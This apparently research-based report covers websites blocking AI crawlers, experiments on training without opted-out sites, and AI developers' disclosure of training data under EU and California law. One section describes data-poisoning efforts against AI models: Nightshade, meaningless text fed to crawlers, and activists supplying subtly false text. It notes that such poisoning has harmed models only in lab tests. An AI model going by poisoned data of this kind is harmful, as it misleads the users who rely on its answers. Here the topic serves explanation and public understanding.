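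Network companies can enforce a website's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default for new customers and let sites charge for access. It also manages robots.txt files for some customers and adds a line with separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found such lines on 26 startup sites, but only one file had a section managed by Cloudflare. They could not see blocks in firewalls, so counts based on robots.txt files may understate how many sites keep crawlers out. But when a network company blocks crawlers by default, a count of blocked sites partly measures the company's choice, as with Twitch's default setting.

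*terms.txt* argues that robots.txt is a poor substitute for a licence because it states a preference that nothing enforces. It cites Cloudflare data showing that GPTBot was the AI crawler sites most often blocked by name and also the one they most often allowed by name. The paper takes this as a sign that site owners want to negotiate, but it may only mean that GPTBot is the best-known AI crawler.

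### Training without the opted-out sites

Fan and colleagues tested whether models get worse when developers respect these blocks. They trained small language models, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on all of FineWeb-Edu, another on only the sites that had not opted out, and a third on those sites minus 1,158 news publishers, to simulate the whole news industry opting out.

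| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6% |

These differences are too small to mean anything. On one test of common sense, the model trained without the opted-out sites scored five points higher than the model trained on all sites, and there is no obvious reason why removing data would help.

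Some losses do not show in the average. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and was easier to mislead with deliberately altered claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on fewer scientific and medical pages, which often contain tables, and fewer newspaper articles.

To compare subjects, they took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from permitted sites and trained it on another 100 billion. In some versions, they added back the opted-out sites on one subject for this last stage.

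| Sites put back | Test | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions on Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Medicine | Questions on biomedical research | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine | Claims about health and science | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Maths and science | School and college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Training on medical sites improved the scores on both medical tests. In a shorter version, with 100 billion tokens in total, it raised one score by 0.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4. The results therefore suggest but don't establish that opt-outs harm medical knowledge, and the harm seems small.

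Republished copies help explain why so little changed. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with pages from the New York Times. These documents made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the version without opted-out sites, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Even so, the model trained without those sites answered slightly fewer questions about facts from the newspaper's articles (27.5%, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on the full dataset).

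The experiment may underestimate the harm to larger models. Both small models scored 32% on a broad test of academic knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, so they had learned too little for blocking to lower their scores much. The tests also mostly covered established facts, while a block mainly withholds pages that a site has yet to publish. Longpre and colleagues worry that training data will become less fresh, which a test of older knowledge would not detect.

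Developers can train much larger models while respecting opt-outs. The makers of Apertus, the model behind the Swiss voting chatbot, removed sites that had blocked AI crawlers, even if Common Crawl had collected the pages before the block. This removed more tokens from English text than from text in other languages, according to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025). They did not train a second version with the opted-out sites, so nobody knows how removing them affected the model.

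### Which sites developers lose first

Some kinds of website block AI crawlers more than others. The 20 domains that lost the most documents in Fan and colleagues' dataset were mainly about news, science and technology, and health. Longpre and colleagues expected training sets that comply with the blocks to shift from news, forums and social media towards the websites of shops and organisations.

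Reputable news sites also restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Suppose a dataset has 900 pages from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites. If blocking removes half of the reputable sites' pages and a tenth of the misinformation sites' pages, 450 reputable pages and 90 pages from misinformation sites remain. The share from misinformation sites rises from 10% to 16.7%, although no one has supplied a false page on purpose.

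The bias created when websites block crawlers resembles non-response bias in a survey, but it is easier to correct because a developer usually knows which site a page came from. The developer can leave out misinformation sites or count the remaining reputable pages more heavily. But the developer can't recover an investigation published only by a newspaper that blocks crawlers, unless someone else has copied or described it.

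### Altered pictures and false text

Some people try to spoil the data instead of withholding it. University of Chicago researchers built two free tools for artists, Glaze and Nightshade, which make changes to pictures that people barely notice but that mislead image generators. Glaze is meant to stop the generators from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to teach them false associations. Some website owners feed crawlers endless meaningless text, and activists have encouraged others to supply text with subtle errors.

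Small amounts of bad data have harmed models in laboratory tests, but in those tests the researchers choose the data and know that the model will train on it. A real developer may remove duplicates, filter out nonsense or drop a suspicious site. Researchers have also shown that ordinary image processing can undo much of the protection that tools like Glaze provide.

There is no good public evidence that sabotage of this kind has made a commercial model worse, but a developer that discovered such damage would have little reason to announce it. Artists who use Glaze may only want to protect their own style, which the tool could do without harming the rest of the model.

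### What AI companies disclose

A site owner who can't learn much from her server log could, in principle, learn more from AI developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on whether they publish each of 100 pieces of information about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100. The companies in the 2024 edition averaged 58, and those in the 2023 edition averaged 37.

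The fall from 58 to 40 does not reliably measure growing secrecy. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and kept only nine unchanged, partly to stop giving credit for vague answers. They also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Training data is one of the areas where companies disclose least. The table shows how many of the questions some companies answered adequately on two topics.

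| Company | How it acquired its data | What the data contains |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable models that anyone can download. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

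### Why developers keep quiet

Companies and researchers usually attribute the secrecy to competition, litigation or security. Competition is the simplest explanation. Choosing and cleaning data takes money and skill, and a detailed description would help rivals copy the result. But IBM answered every question about its data and still sells its models. IBM may have less to lose than a company competing to build the most capable model.

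Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data. These lawsuits give developers a reason to hide information from contributors in particular, because an author who finds her book on a list of training data has evidence for a claim. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Legal risk may also help explain why companies stay silent when, by the unravelling argument, silence should make people assume the worst. A developer may prefer vague suspicion to publishing a list that its opponents can use in court.

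Security is a weaker reason for withholding basic facts about data. A complete list of sources might help a saboteur decide where to plant false text, but a statement that a model learned from users' conversations would not. Anthropic and Google have cited security to explain some of their secrecy, yet both disclose how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can publish this kind of information with little risk.

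### Disclosure rules in Europe and California

Two laws now require developers to publish something about their training data.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Assembly Bill 2013 |
| Start date | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 1 January 2026 |
| Requirement | A "sufficiently detailed" summary on an official template | A "high-level" summary |
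| Enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | No penalty in the law itself |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data produced by other AI models. For scraped websites, most developers must name only the largest 10% of domains by amount of content, so the owner of a small site may be unable to tell from the summary whether the developer used her pages. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can disclose less about data they have licensed.

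In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for developers' public summaries of training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large developers had released updated models since the template for the summaries came out. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that did not claim to be the required summary. Of the five documents, Apertus's scored highest for transparency, at 93%, and Microsoft's scored lowest, at 33%. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

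A summary can get a high score without containing much information. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, got 87% partly because the template requires so little information about such data. The developers who published early may also have had the least to fear from doing so.

The search took place before the Commission could enforce the rule, so large developers may have published summaries since. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues had worried that officials might prioritize other parts of the law. In November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

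In California, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the disclosures required by law by the deadline, according to the legal news site Mondaq. xAI sued shortly before the deadline to have the law declared unconstitutional. AI CERTs, which sells AI courses, also lists Meta, Stability, Midjourney and Character.AI among the companies that published on time. AI CERTs describes OpenAI's sources as publicly available material, data from partners and contributions from users. A newspaper or forum member can't tell from these categories whether OpenAI used their work.

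Vague answers may be enough to comply with California's disclosure law. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and left out details that companies consider competitively sensitive. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to follow their example.

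### Whether disclosure changes anything

No published study shows that either law has changed contributors' trust, the number of sites that block crawlers, or the number that license their content. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the stated aim of California's law was to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how much confidence to have in them, so the law was not mainly about contributors.

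Researchers could use robots.txt files to measure how disclosure affects blocking, because site owners can set separate rules for each developer. Suppose that 20% of a group of news sites block developer A and 15% block developer B. Developer A then publishes a detailed summary of its training data, and B publishes nothing. If 22% of the sites block A and 21% block B a few months later, blocking has risen by two percentage points for A and six for B. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the summary reduced blocking of A by four points.

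The comparison would be less reliable if A had chosen to publish because it expected a good reception. The EU's deadlines reduce this problem a little, since they depend on when a developer released its model. Perhaps few website owners will read the summaries, though. An owner who finds her site listed might block the crawler for the first time or ask for payment, so a researcher should count licences as well as blocks.
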